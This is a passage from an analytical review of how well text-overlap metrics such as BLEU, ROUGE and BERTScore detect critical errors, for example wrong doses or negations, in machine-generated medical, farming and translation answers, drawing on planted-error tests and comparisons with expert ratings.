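Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, tested 25 metrics on six kinds of text, including translations, summaries and image captions. They wrote 34 templates, which are rules for changing a sentence. One adds a negation ("It will not rain on Monday"). Another changes a number, such as a cricketer's birth year from 1990 to 1950. Others swap names or replace a word with its opposite. Fifteen computer science graduates then rated, from 0 to 10, how much each kind of change alters the meaning. Sai and colleagues repeatedly split the raters into two random groups. The groups' average ratings had a Kendall correlation of 0.79, so the raters largely agreed on which changes altered the meaning most.

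The test compares the fall in the human score with the fall in the metric's score:

$$d = \big(h(\hat p)-h(p)\big)-\big(f(\hat p)-f(p)\big)$$

Here *p* is the original text, *p̂* is the altered text, *h* is the human score and *f* is the metric's score, with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1. If both scores fall by the same amount, *d* is zero. Suppose the raters gave a tenfold overdose of urea a penalty of 9 out of 10, so that the human score fell by 0.9. ROUGE-1 for the 13-word rice instruction falls by only 0.08, so *d* would be −0.82.

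BERTScore, BLEURT and MoverScore (another score that compares word vectors) deviated substantially from the human ratings of translations when a template added a negation, changed a name or a number, or replaced a word with its opposite. Yet these three had been among the metrics that agreed best with human ratings of ordinary system output, so a developer who chose a metric for its correlation with human ratings could easily have picked one of them.

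The subtraction works well only if the two scales have a similar spread. Raw BERTScores stay within a narrow range, so BERTScore could fall for every error and still deviate from a human score that falls by 0.9. BERTScore did well when a template changed "2 hours" to "two hours", and when Sai and colleagues replaced the text with a different correct reference. The narrow range may have made these results look better than they were, because a score that rarely falls far will seem insensitive to good paraphrases as well as to errors.

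The graduates also rated kinds of change rather than individual sentences, so a change from 60 kg of urea to 65 kg gets the same rating as a change to 600 kg.

### A harmless edit for comparison

Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, avoid the problem of scales by comparing how each metric responds to two edits of the same size. They took 100 restaurant reviews and edited each by hand in four ways. For "But the staff was so horrible to us", the harmless edit changes "us" to "him" and the critical edit changes "horrible" to "nice". A third version makes both changes, and the fourth is nonsense ("But the team was so to him").

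The average BERTScore was still 0.85 after one critical error. The average scores for the harmless edit and the critical edit differed by at most three points out of 100 on BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore. Only the nonsense scored far lower. In one restaurant review, changing "the best" pizza to "the worst" gave a BERTScore of 0.86, while changing "thin crusted pizza" to "thin layer pizza" gave 0.90.

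The harmless edit changes the meaning a little, since being horrible to him is not the same as being horrible to us. It preserves only the reviewer's opinion. A slightly lower score is therefore fair, but an edit that turns a complaint into praise should lower the score much more.

Saadany and Orăsan also scored 1,700 real tweets translated by Twitter's translation service. Native speakers of each language marked whether each translation kept the feeling of the original. BERTScore did better on these tweets. They translated the 1,400 English tweets back into English for scoring, and BERTScore's average fell steadily as the number of errors in conveying that feeling rose. For the 300 Arabic and Spanish tweets, the average was 8 points higher for good translations than for those with a critical error.

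Such averages may help to compare systems, but the scores for individual tweets could still be badly wrong. The translation "What is this amount of anger, I don't get it!" scored 0.89, although the reference had "happiness" instead of "anger". "My love is like clouds, always fill me with joy" scored only 0.52, although it kept the feeling and its reference differed mainly in starting with "Sweetie" instead of "My love is".

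### Grading the errors by severity

*DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) is a much larger test set, with 31,000 examples of 35 kinds of change. The researchers took machine translations of sentences in ten languages, corrected the serious mistakes, and introduced one new mistake into each. The reference sentences are 15 to 25 words long, about the length of a short instruction to a farmer.

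Karpinska and colleagues rated repeating the last word or dropping the full stop as minor, because a reader can easily recover the meaning. They rated changing a number, replacing a word with its opposite or adding "not" as critical. The wrong numbers had to be plausible, so a month could only become another number from 1 to 12. Plausible wrong numbers are a fair model of the errors that matter in advice, since a farmer is more likely to question 6,000 kg of urea than 80 kg.

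Metrics that use a trained model, including BERTScore, were much better than word-matching metrics at scoring the original above the altered copy. But this comparison ignores the margin, so a critical error that lowers the score by a thousandth of a point still counts as detected. Karpinska and colleagues also looked at the size of the drop and found that a missing full stop or a repeated word was sometimes hard to tell apart from a wrong number or gender. BERTScore was sensitive to untranslated words but relatively insensitive to a wrong gender. Readers are more likely to miss a wrong pronoun or a believable wrong dose than an untranslated word, because the sentence still reads fluently.

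### Missing endings and a search for unpunished changes

*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a less strict standard. A metric passes a test if its score keeps falling as the researchers add more of one kind of error, however small the fall. Most metrics passed most of the 18 tests of fluency and consistency, which included negated sentences and swapped names. BLEU passed all the tests for translation. The researchers point out that BLEU still agrees less well with human ratings than newer metrics do, so passing is little evidence of a metric's overall quality.

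One of the failures matters for advice. When He and colleagues cut more and more words from the end of human-written news summaries, the F1 version of BERTScore did not fall steadily. Recall dropped, as it should, but precision rose and cancelled out the drop. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L failed the same test. The researchers suspect that different summaries of an article are most alike at the beginning, so cutting the end removes the words least likely to match. Expert advice may follow the same pattern if it opens with the standard treatment and finishes with the warnings, as the agronomist's answer about urea on maize did.

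They recommend reporting precision and recall alongside F1, or giving recall more weight. Recall would expose a missing warning, but used alone it favors longer text. When He and colleagues submitted whole news articles as their own summaries, BERTScore recall rose from 0.27 to 0.33, while F1 fell from 0.22 to 0.07.

None of the 18 tests changes a number. Wrong numbers did appear in a separate experiment, where a program searched for changes to translations that BERTScore would not penalise. The program tried deleting each word or replacing it with one of up to 16 others: eight that a language model predicted for that position and eight with similar vectors. It kept whichever change left BERTScore highest, then repeated the search. In one result, "seven coworkers" became "eight coworkers" and the score rose by 0.28%.

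A search that keeps only the changes a metric misses is bound to find some. When He and colleagues turned such patterns into general rules and applied them to the whole dataset, BERTScore missed the resulting errors in only some of the sentences. The experiment therefore shows that BERTScore can miss a wrong number, but not that it usually does. He and colleagues also acknowledge that their artificial errors cover real-world ones poorly.

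### Training a metric on the errors it misses

Developers can train a metric on examples of an error it misses, and this works at least for that kind of error. Zhang and colleagues' test with swapped words includes results for BERT models that other researchers had trained to recognise paraphrases. A model trained only on ordinary pairs of questions scored 0.35, worse than guessing, because it usually rated the false paraphrase higher. With swapped pairs added to its training, the same kind of model scored 0.83, well above BERTScore's 0.69.

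Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, tried the same remedy for negation. BLEURT-20, a widely used version of BLEURT, had given 0.67 to a negated paraphrase of the reference. They assembled 68,780 sentence pairs, half negated (labelled 0) and half paraphrased (labelled 1), and added 9,264 translations with human ratings so that the metric would still detect other errors. They then trained a very small version of BLEURT on most of this material and called the result NegBLEURT.

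Karpinska and colleagues' test set can be used to check whether the improvement extends to other errors. The table gives each metric's sensitivity, a weighted measure of how far a change lowers its score. An unrelated sentence lowers NegBLEURT about twice as far as BLEURT-20 (1.64 against 0.81), so the last two columns give each drop as a percentage of the same metric's drop for an unrelated sentence.

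| Planted change | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT | BLEURT-20, relative | NegBLEURT, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 | 19% | 57% |
| Opposite | 0.09 | 0.38 | 11% | 23% |
| Wrong name | 0.20 | 0.38 | 25% | 23% |
| Wrong number | 0.05 | 0.09 | 6% | 5% |
| Wrong gender | 0.10 | 0.02 | 12% | 1% |
| Misspelled word | 0.06 | 0.28 | 7% | 17% |
| Last word repeated four times | 0.17 | 0.05 | 21% | 3% |

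BLEURT-20's score fell more when the last word was repeated than when the sentence was negated, and over three times as much as when a number was wrong. NegBLEURT's score fell far more for negation than for any other change in the table. NegBLEURT was also more sensitive than BERTScore, which had been the most sensitive metric in the original study to both negation (0.21) and opposites (0.15).

The increases in sensitivity to wrong numbers (from 0.05 to 0.09) and to wrong names disappear after adjusting for the wider spread of NegBLEURT's scores. A misspelling now lowers the score three times as much as a wrong number does.

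The improvement on opposites is weak evidence for Anschütz and colleagues' view that the metric learned to do more than look for "not", because the training data included opposites. The largest source was a collection of Wikipedia claims and refutations, and many of the refutations replace a word with its opposite. When they left that source out, sensitivity to opposites fell from 0.38 to 0.10, about the level of BLEURT-20, and sensitivity to negation fell to 0.35. The source made up most of the training data, so the metric may simply have had too few examples left.

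NegBLEURT also started from a much smaller model than BLEURT-20, so some of the differences in the table, including the loss on gender, may not come from the training on negation. Anschütz and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by comparing a model that turns whole sentences into vectors with the same model after retraining. An unrelated sentence lowered the similarity score about equally in both versions. Sensitivity to negation rose from 0.14 to 0.65 and to opposites from 0.07 to 0.24. Sensitivity to wrong numbers went from 0.01 to 0.02, and sensitivity to wrong names fell from 0.12 to 0.04.

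Training a metric on negation therefore helps little if a service's main risks are wrong doses and wrong products. A metric for that service would need to be trained on examples of both errors and tested on a separate set of them.

### Medical sentences and their corrections

Medical error-correction datasets could supply examples for these tests. *MEDRECT* (Iwase, Okuyama and Iwasawa, 2025) contains medical texts in Japanese and English, about half of which have one wrong sentence, paired with its correction. It tests whether language models can find and fix the error, but the pairs also suit a planted-error test, with the wrong sentence as the answer and its correction as the reference.

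In one English text, a man has blisters spreading from his right hand up his forearm, and "Doxycycline is prescribed after physical exam." The correction changes one of the six words, replacing doxycycline, an antibiotic, with itraconazole, which treats fungal infections. Against the correction, the wrong sentence scores 0.83 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L and 0.76 on BLEU-4.

Iwase and colleagues themselves grade the models' corrections by ROUGE-1, BERTScore and BLEURT. A model that labels a faulty text correct gets 0, but one that identifies the error and substitutes another unsuitable drug in the same sentence still gets 0.83 on ROUGE-1. OpenAI's GPT-5 identified the faulty sentence in 96% of the English texts that had one, and its average ROUGE-1 was 0.69. These figures suggest that a wrong drug in the expected wording can outscore many of a capable model's corrections, although one short sentence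 is not a fair comparison with an average over 243 texts.

Some pairs are less suitable because the correction changes the wording as well as the facts. In one Japanese text, a nutrition team proposes a feeding tube through the stomach wall for a dying patient. In the corrected sentence, the team prioritizes less invasive methods. The two sentences share few words, so a low score would reflect the rewriting as much as the error.

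Wrong doses are also scarce. Of the 243 errors in the English texts, 98 concern the diagnosis, 70 the choice of medicine and only three the dose. The Japanese texts have eight dose errors out of 367. These proportions don't measure how often doctors or computer systems get a dose wrong, because the texts come from licensing exams and, in the Japanese set, an automated process inserted the errors. Clinicians did not systematically check either set, whereas two clinicians independently reviewed all 2,506 English, Chinese and Arabic texts in *MedErrBench*, a 2026 collection that Iwase and colleagues describe.

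A program could add thousands of wrong doses to a collection like these, since changing a number takes no medical knowledge. An expert would still have to label how serious each error is, because doubling the dose is harmless with some medicines and dangerous with others. A metric trained to treat every changed number as equally serious would have the same flaw as one that gives every word the same weight.

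## Comparing scores with expert ratings, answer by answer

By planting an error in an answer, researchers can see how a score changes with a mistake they chose. Real systems make their own mistakes, sometimes several in one answer, and many of their answers are correct but incomplete. To test a score on these answers, researchers compare it with experts' ratings of each one.

Studies of medical answers, plant descriptions and farming advice have all found weak agreement between overlap scores and expert ratings, but weak agreement has several possible causes, some unrelated to the score.

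### Doctors' ratings of medical answers

In *MORQA*, Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) collected 16,041 expert judgments of answers to patients' questions in English and Chinese. Some questions come with photographs of a wound or skin problem. Three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Chat) wrote most of the answers. For 40 English questions from a 2017 consumer health contest, the researchers reused the contest's answers and ratings.

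Two dermatologists rated the English answers about skin, and two doctors who specialise in general surgery and emergency medicine rated those about wounds. They gave each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 for overall quality, and separate marks for factual accuracy, completeness, writing style and other qualities. They could see the reference answers but were free to disagree with them. One rater, who had a Chinese medical education but was not practising, judged whether the facts in each Chinese answer agreed with the references.

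The table shows how well three scores agreed with these ratings. Each figure is the average of Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlation coefficients. For BERTScore, Yim and colleagues used the best match among each question's references (three for wound questions and about nine for skin questions). They used a variant of the usual BLEU formula.

| Answers | Rated for | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
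|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, skin | Overall quality | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| English, consumer health | Overall quality | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| English, wounds | Overall quality | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Chinese, skin | Agreement with references | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Chinese, general medicine | Agreement with references | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Chinese, wounds | Agreement with references | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

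Kendall's coefficient shows most clearly how weak these correlations are, because it is based on how pairs of answers are ordered. For ROUGE-L on the English wound answers, it was 0.10. If no two answers were tied, that would mean ROUGE-L ranked 55% of pairs in the same order as the doctors did, compared with 50% for guessing. BERTScore's coefficient of 0.18 would mean 59%. Ties are common on a three-point scale, so the true percentages are probably a little higher.

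BERTScore did comparatively well on two of the Chinese sets, about level with the language models that Yim and colleagues tried as graders. They suggest this is because the answers were shorter. One printed reference, for a photograph of a sore foot, reads in full "Consider plantar wart." A wrong diagnosis changes most of an answer that short, so little correct text remains to keep the score high. The rater's task may also have helped, because the rater judged agreement with the references, which is closer than overall quality to what an overlap score measures. But the same rater had the same task for the Chinese wound answers, where BERTScore reached only 0.12 and ROUGE-L zero.

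Overall quality combines several things, but a patient with an infected wound most needs the facts to be right. On the English wound answers, ROUGE-L's average correlation with the doctors' marks fell to 0.08, and BERTScore's to about 0.15, when only factual accuracy was counted. Both metrics correlated better with the marks for writing style (0.17 and 0.20). On the skin answers, both correlated better with accuracy (0.20 and 0.31) than with style (0.12 and 0.19).

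The coefficients behind the 0.08 also differed. Pearson's was 0.17, but Spearman's and Kendall's were both 0.03. Pearson's coefficient gives extreme values more weight, so a few very poor answers with very low scores may account for most of ROUGE-L's agreement with the experts. Its ranking of the other answers had almost nothing to do with their accuracy.

### Two correct answers can share few words

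Scores and expert ratings agree only weakly, partly because experts write differently from one another. Yim and colleagues measured this by scoring one doctor's answer to each wound question against the other two doctors' answers. The doctors accepted 97.5% of one another's answers, so a good measure of correctness should score nearly all of them highly. The table compares the doctors' answers with GPT-4o's answers to the same questions.

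| | Doctors, English | GPT-4o, English | Doctors, Chinese | GPT-4o, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' assessment | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| BLEU | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| BERTScore | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The experts rated GPT-4o's answers lower than the doctors', but the doctors' answers did not score higher on any measure. A developer who read only the last three rows would conclude that the model was as good as the doctors in English and perhaps better in Chinese.

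The comparison favours GPT-4o, because its answers had three references to match and the doctors' had only two. Suppose an answer's score is its best match among the references, and its ROUGE-L varies across references following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of three would then be about 0.014 higher on average than the best of two, and GPT-4o's lead in English is only 0.015. With equal numbers of references, the doctors might have matched GPT-4o or scored slightly higher. An extra reference is far too small an advantage to explain the Chinese result, where GPT-4o's ROUGE-L is more than double the doctors'.

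The figures in the top row may not be on the same scale either. For the doctors, Yim and colleagues calculated the share of answers that another doctor found acceptable. GPT-4o's figure looks like an average rating, in which a partly correct answer gets half a mark. The gap between 0.98 and 0.86 could therefore be somewhat misleading, though the gap in Chinese is much larger.

Overlap can be even lower when answers are longer and questions are more open. In *Reading Between the Chapters* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026), two language models separately wrote reference answers to questions about 14 classic works of fiction, such as why a detective removes a green lamp from a boat. A third model graded the answers against the text, with the identity of the model that wrote each one hidden, and both sets averaged 91.4 out of 100. Yet the two answers to each question, compared with each other,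 had an average ROUGE-1 of 0.28 and ROUGE-L of 0.20.

Some of this comes from the difference in length. The two models' answers averaged 31 and 51 words, and even if every word of a 31-word answer also occurred in a 51-word one, ROUGE-1 would be only 0.76. Most of it must come from different wording and choices of detail.

The first version of Sumit and colleagues' question-answering system scored 0.26 on ROUGE-1 and 0.16 on ROUGE-L against the same references. Its ROUGE-1 score was only 0.02 below that of a good answer, even though another language model judged 17% of its answers to be about the wrong events or to contradict the reference on the main point. These figures may not carry over to medical or farming advice, because questions about novels leave more room for interpretation than questions about wounds, and because models both wrote and graded the references. The doctors' ROUGE-L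 of 0.44 in English suggests that such advice is more uniform, but if an acceptable answer scores 0.44, a wrong answer could still score well above it.

### Plant descriptions

In *Beyond BLEU*, Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025) tested a French-language system that answers questions about a plant from a botanist's written description of it. One biodiversity expert rated 100 randomly chosen answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy and four other qualities. The correlation with accuracy was 0.22 for BLEU, 0.29 for ROUGE-L and 0.32 for BERTScore. It was 0.35 for the expert's fluency ratings, so in this sample those ratings predicted accuracy about as well as BERTScore did.

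Nainia and colleagues warn that answers with high scores can still contain critical errors. Their printed examples mostly show the opposite problem, since all three answers got full marks for accuracy but two had low scores. One question asks for the colour of the hairs on the underside of a plant's leaflets. In the paper's English translation, the reference is "The hairs are white." and the system answered that the underside "is covered with semi-erect, fairly dense white hairs". This answer is correct and more informative than the reference, but it scored 0.02 on BLEU and 0.22 on ROUGE-L. The false answer "The hairs are black" would have scored 0.75 on ROUGE-L by the same formula.

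The third example, a list of plant organs, has a ROUGE-L of 0.80 and a BERTScore of 0.96 even though it leaves out the peduncle, the stalk that carries the flowers. The expert took off one mark for completeness. This is the closest any of the examples comes to a faulty answer with a high score, and the fault is minor.

The sample can't have contained many seriously wrong answers. The average accuracy mark was 4.74 out of 5, so the 100 answers lost 26 marks in total. If the expert gave only whole marks, at least 74 answers got a 5 and no more than six got a 1. The correlations with accuracy therefore depend on a small number of answers and would be uncertain even if several experts had agreed on every mark.

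### Farming advice

Collis and colleagues ran a similar test with 114 questions on smallholder farming. Agronomists in Kenya and India chose some of the questions themselves and took others from nearly 29,000 that users had asked the five advisory services. They also wrote the reference answers. Several language models then answered the questions, and the agronomists rated the models' answers for factual correctness, comprehensiveness, relevance, intelligibility and whether a farmer could act on them.

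The researchers compared these ratings with ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, two other measures of shared n-grams, and a measure that represents each whole text as a single vector and compares the vectors. Several of these measures had statistically significant correlations with the ratings, but none had even a low-to-medium correlation with more than one of the five criteria. Only the scores from a language model used as a grader correlated that well with more than one. The test did not include BLEU or BERTScore.

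Collis and colleagues had expected little overlap in wording. They also found it hard to write useful questions with only one correct answer. The right amount of fertiliser depends on what grew in the field before, how much the farmer has already applied, and which products are available and affordable. If a question omits these details, an agronomist who assumes that the farmer has spread manure will recommend less urea than one who assumes bare soil. Both can be right, but a system that gives the second answer will score lower if the first agronomist wrote the reference. More references would help only if they covered different assumptions as well as different wordings.

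As with the plant descriptions, nearly all the answers were good. The agronomists rated every model very highly, with no statistically significant differences between them.

### Correlation when nearly every answer is good

A correlation coefficient depends on how much the answers differ in quality. If almost all of them are equally good, most of the variation in scores comes from wording. *Correlation in restricted ranges of data* (Bland and Altman, 2011) discusses this effect using a study of 150 adults with diabetes. Waist size and body mass index had a correlation of 0.85 across the whole group, but the correlation was different within separate bands of body mass index.

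An experiment with ancient medical texts shows how large the effect can be for overlap scores. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had three language models translate 20 passages by Galen, a second-century Greek physician. Ten came from a work of medical theory and ten from a book of drug recipes. Specialists scored each of the 60 translations by deducting points from 100 for errors, with a critical error losing 25 times as many points as a minor one. The theory translations were almost all good, averaging 95 with a standard deviation of 4.8. The recipe translations averaged 80 with a standard deviation of 26.2, because all three models did very badly on two passages full of rare plants and minerals.

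| Pearson correlation with specialists' marks | Theory | Recipes | All 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.08 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| BERTScore | −0.10 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The same program, used on translations by the same models, looks useless in one column and excellent in the next. If the score rises in a straight line with quality and scatters equally around that line in both groups, a standard formula predicts how far a narrower range should lower the correlation:

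$$r' = \frac{rk}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2k^2}}$$

Here *r* is the correlation in the group with the wider range of quality, *r′* is the predicted correlation in the narrower group, and *k* is the standard deviation of quality in the narrower group divided by that in the wider one. For the Galen translations, *k* is 4.8/26.2, or about 0.18, so BERTScore's correlation should drop from 0.85 to about 0.28. The actual correlation of −0.10 is lower, but with only 30 translations the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.44 to 0.27. The narrow range explains much of the fall, and perhaps nearly all.

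The high figure for the recipes also calls for caution, because a few disastrous translations can produce a strong correlation even if the score can't rank the others. Across all 60 translations, BERTScore's Pearson coefficient was 0.75 but its Spearman coefficient was 0.43. Zainaldin and colleagues conclude that the scores can't distinguish among good translations.

The weak correlations in the plant and farming studies therefore don't settle whether overlap scores would detect bad answers, because the experts found so few. They do suggest that the scores are of little use for choosing between good answers. Developers increasingly face that choice as language models improve, because most answers are acceptable and errors are rare.

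### When the experts disagree

Ratings also contain errors. Sumit and colleagues collected four scores from 1 to 10 for each of 191 answers about the novels: three from individual readers who knew the books and one from a panel of four people at a university English department. Everyone had the reference answer, the text of the book and a detailed marking scheme, but the correlation between any two sets of scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.78. One answer explained the wrong event in Jane Austen's *Persuasion*. Two readers gave it 6.25 and 7.5, while the third reader and the panel each gave it 1.

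No automatic score can agree perfectly with ratings that don't agree with each other. If the raters' errors are random,

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho}$$

where *r*<sub>true</sub> is the correlation between the score and the real quality of the answers, and *ρ* is the reliability of the ratings, meaning the correlation to expect between two equally good raters. With a reliability of 0.28, a perfect score would have an observed correlation of only 0.53. With 0.78 it would reach 0.88.

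Averaging several raters reduces the problem. After setting aside differences in how strict the raters were, Sumit and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.46 for one set of scores and 0.77 for the average of all four sets. Averaging therefore raises the highest possible correlation from 0.68 to 0.88.

The plant study had only one expert, so nobody can calculate how reliable those ratings are. Nainia and colleagues recommend using several experts in future. If the ratings' reliability were 0.5, BERTScore's correlation of 0.32 with them would correspond to a correlation of 0.45 with true accuracy, which is still too weak for judging a particular answer.

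Neither rater disagreement nor a narrow range fully explains the medical results. On the English wound answers, the three strongest language-model graders had average correlations of 0.37 to 0.40 with the doctors' overall ratings, compared with 0.15 for ROUGE-L and 0.22 for BERTScore. These correlations were all based on the same answers and ratings, so the doctors' ratings reflected differences in quality that the overlap scores missed.

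### Dangerous errors and the correlation coefficient

Even a reliable correlation can be a poor guide to safety, because dangerous errors may be too rare to affect it much. Suppose an agronomist rates 100 answers about fertiliser. Forty-nine are complete and correct, so they get 1. Another 49 leave out something useful and get 0.5. The other two are complete but recommend ten times the right dose, so they get 0. Suppose two hypothetical metrics also score these answers.

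| Answers | Agronomist | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 complete and correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 49 incomplete | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 with a tenfold overdose | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation with agronomist | | 0.86 | 0.39 |

Score A measures completeness perfectly but doesn't measure whether doses are correct, while Score B detects only the two overdoses. A developer who picked the score with the higher correlation would pick A, and both overdoses would get full marks. Likewise, BERTScore's correlation of 0.41 on the consumer health questions doesn't establish whether it detects dangerous errors, and neither would a correlation of 0.9. The evidence that overlap scores miss wrong doses comes from the formulas and the planted-error tests.

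The weak correlations in *MORQA* show that an answer's overlap score is a poor predictor of how a doctor would rate it. A service that rejected every answer scoring below some cut-off would lose many good answers and let many bad ones through. *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025) reports closer agreement with human ratings for whole systems than for single answers.

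Experts can test for dangerous errors more directly by counting them. In *RadEval* (2025), a study of computer-written radiology reports, radiologists counted the clinically significant errors in each report, and the researchers checked whether reports with higher scores had fewer. ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore showed no significant relationship with the error counts when reports on all cases were pooled. But when the researchers compared only reports on the same case, BLEU and BERTScore were among the three measures that best tracked significant errors. No measure tracked the number of insignificant errors.

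This result favors overlap scores more than most of the correlations above, though radiology reports follow a more regular format than advice to a patient or a farmer. A likely explanation is that some references are easier to match than others. A short, conventional reference produces high scores even for mediocre reports, and a long or unusual one produces low scores even for good reports. Comparing reports on the same case removes that variation. If the same holds for advice, BLEU or BERTScore could help a developer choose the better of two answers to one question, but a single cut-off for every question would work badly, because a score of 0.5 might be high for a question about when to plant beans and low for one about a urea dose.

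## Where similarity to an expert's answer does rank systems correctly

Overlap scores are better at comparing whole systems, which developers often have to do, than at comparing single answers. The strongest evidence comes from *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, by Sarvesh Soni and Dina Demner-Fushman of the US National Library of Medicine. They collected answers from 28 systems to 100 patients' questions about hospital stays. Medical students rated all 2,800 answers, and the researchers checked whether each automatic score ranked the systems as the students did.

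### Twenty-eight systems and 100 hospital questions

The questions came from public health forums, and the researchers matched each one with a relevant excerpt from real hospital notes. Clinicians wrote a reference answer to each question of about 75 words, which was also the limit for the systems' answers. Twenty-four of the systems were entries in a public contest, and the other four were simpler ones for comparison.

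Twenty-six students took part, and three of them rated each answer independently. A physician first reviewed each student's ratings of five answers and corrected any misunderstandings. The students judged whether the answer addressed the question (yes, partially or no), whether it used or contradicted the patient's notes, and whether it added correct or incorrect general medical knowledge. The table shows how often all three chose the same label, and how often they would have agreed if they had picked labels at random in the same overall proportions.

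| Judgement | All three agreed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 40% | 14% |
| Uses the patient's notes | 66% | 57% |
| Uses general knowledge | 45% | 35% |

The students disagreed a lot about individual answers, especially on the last two judgements, but their ranking of the systems was much steadier. When Soni and Demner-Fushman kept only one student's rating of each answer, the order of the systems on the first judgement hardly changed.

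They compared rankings using Kendall's coefficient, usually written as the Greek letter tau. It counts pairs. If no systems are tied,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where *n* is the number of systems, *C* is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and *D* is the number that they put in opposite orders. Twenty-eight systems make 378 pairs. On whether the systems answered the question, BERTScore's ranking agreed with the students' at a tau of 0.56, which means about 295 pairs in the same order and 83 in the opposite order. ROUGE-1 reached 0.44, or about 272 pairs against 106. A second way of combining the students' ratings, which gives more weight to reliable raters, produced 0.52 and 0.41. A random ranking of 28 systems would give a tau between −0.26 and 0.26 about 95% of the time, so neither result is likely to be luck. Still, a developer who picked the better of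 two systems by BERTScore would have disagreed with the students about one time in five.

One of the printed cases suggests why the scores did this well. The son or daughter of an 88-year-old woman asks whether their mother needed the antibiotics she received after a head injury. According to the notes, a chest x-ray showed she was developing pneumonia. The best answer explains this. Another wrongly says the antibiotics were a precaution against infection from the head injury, and a third says no information is available. With the citation numbers removed, their ROUGE-1 scores against the clinician's answer are 0.50, 0.27 and 0.24. Both bad answers leave out most of what the clinician wrote about the x-ray and the pneumonia, so they share few words with the clinician's answer. But if the best answer said "meningitis" wherever it says "pneumonia", it would still score 0.47.

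Systems that often evade the question or explain the wrong thing will therefore have lower averages. Whether the averages also identify systems that make small, dangerous errors is a different matter, and the students' ratings can't settle it. An answer can deal with a question directly and be wrong. The instructions to the students include an answer that gets a "yes" for dealing with the question and also a mark for contradicting the notes, because it says that the patient has viral meningitis. (The second mark is debatable, since the notes also say that a virus was the likely cause.)

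BERTScore also agreed fairly well with the ranking for general knowledge, at 0.48 or 0.55 depending on how the researchers combined the ratings. In this ranking, a system gained a point for adding appropriate knowledge and lost one for adding false or contradictory knowledge. Raters found appropriate additions in 27% of ratings and false or contradictory ones in only 3.8%, so the ranking mostly reflects how often a system added any knowledge.

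The raters were also students rather than practising clinicians, and most of the systems' answers depended on facts in the notes given to the systems. A system answering a farmer's question about urea may have no such document to draw on.

### A different reference can reverse the ranking

All of these results used answers written by clinicians as the reference. Soni and Demner-Fushman also tried a cheaper reference, which joined the question to the sentences in the notes that annotators had marked as essential. With this reference, BLEU's ranking of the systems correlated negatively with the students' ranking on whether the question was answered (tau = −0.39). BLEU put about 263 of the 378 pairs of systems in the wrong order, so a developer would have done better to choose the system with the lower score.

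The same BLEU scores agreed with the students' ranking on use of the notes, at 0.31 to 0.44, probably because some systems mostly repeated the notes. The researchers say that answers did badly on the first judgement mainly because they rephrased the notes without addressing the patient's question. Copying the notes raises overlap with a reference made of notes and counts as using them, but it may not answer the patient.

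The contest's results had already shown how much changing the reference can matter. *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) gives two sets of results for the same 24 entries. Both include a relevance score, which is the average of six measures including BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore. The first set used notes and questions as the reference, and the second used the clinicians' answers.

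| Team | Relevance rank, notes | Relevance rank, clinicians' answers | BERTScore, notes | BERTScore, clinicians' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMIS Lab | 1 | 24 | 53.9 | 19.1 |
| Neural | 2 | 18 | 39.1 | 30.6 |
| FK | 10 | 1 | 28.2 | 40.2 |
| UIC | 13 | 3 | 24.6 | 41.7 |

DMIS Lab fell from first to last with the same answers. Across all 24 teams, the two relevance rankings have a Spearman correlation of only about 0.21. The organisers revised their list of essential sentences between the two sets of results, which may explain some of the change in rankings. It can't explain most of it, because the later study used the revised list to score the systems against both kinds of reference, and the system with the highest average score against the notes still had the lowest against the clinicians' answers.

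When a developer is short of expert answers and uses passages from a manual as references instead, a higher score might mean less useful advice. If the passage on fertilising rice covers soil types, storage and five crop stages, a system that repeats it will probably score higher than one that tells the farmer how much urea to apply this week.

The contest's organisers describe human evaluation as the gold standard but did not have time for it before publishing their results. According to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), the following year's contest again scored answers with BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and three other measures.

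### Why an average can work when single scores fail

Soni and Demner-Fushman found that automatic scores agree with human evaluation more closely for whole systems than for single answers. They recommend using the scores to compare systems and to notice when a new version gets worse, and having experts review answers that are ambiguous or high-risk. They also say that their findings don't justify replacing human evaluation where safety is critical.

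As Papineni and colleagues argued for BLEU, chance differences in wording, such as whether the expert wrote "lung infection" or "pneumonia", mostly average out over a large test. The test must be larger when the real difference between the systems is small compared with the effect of these wording differences on scores.

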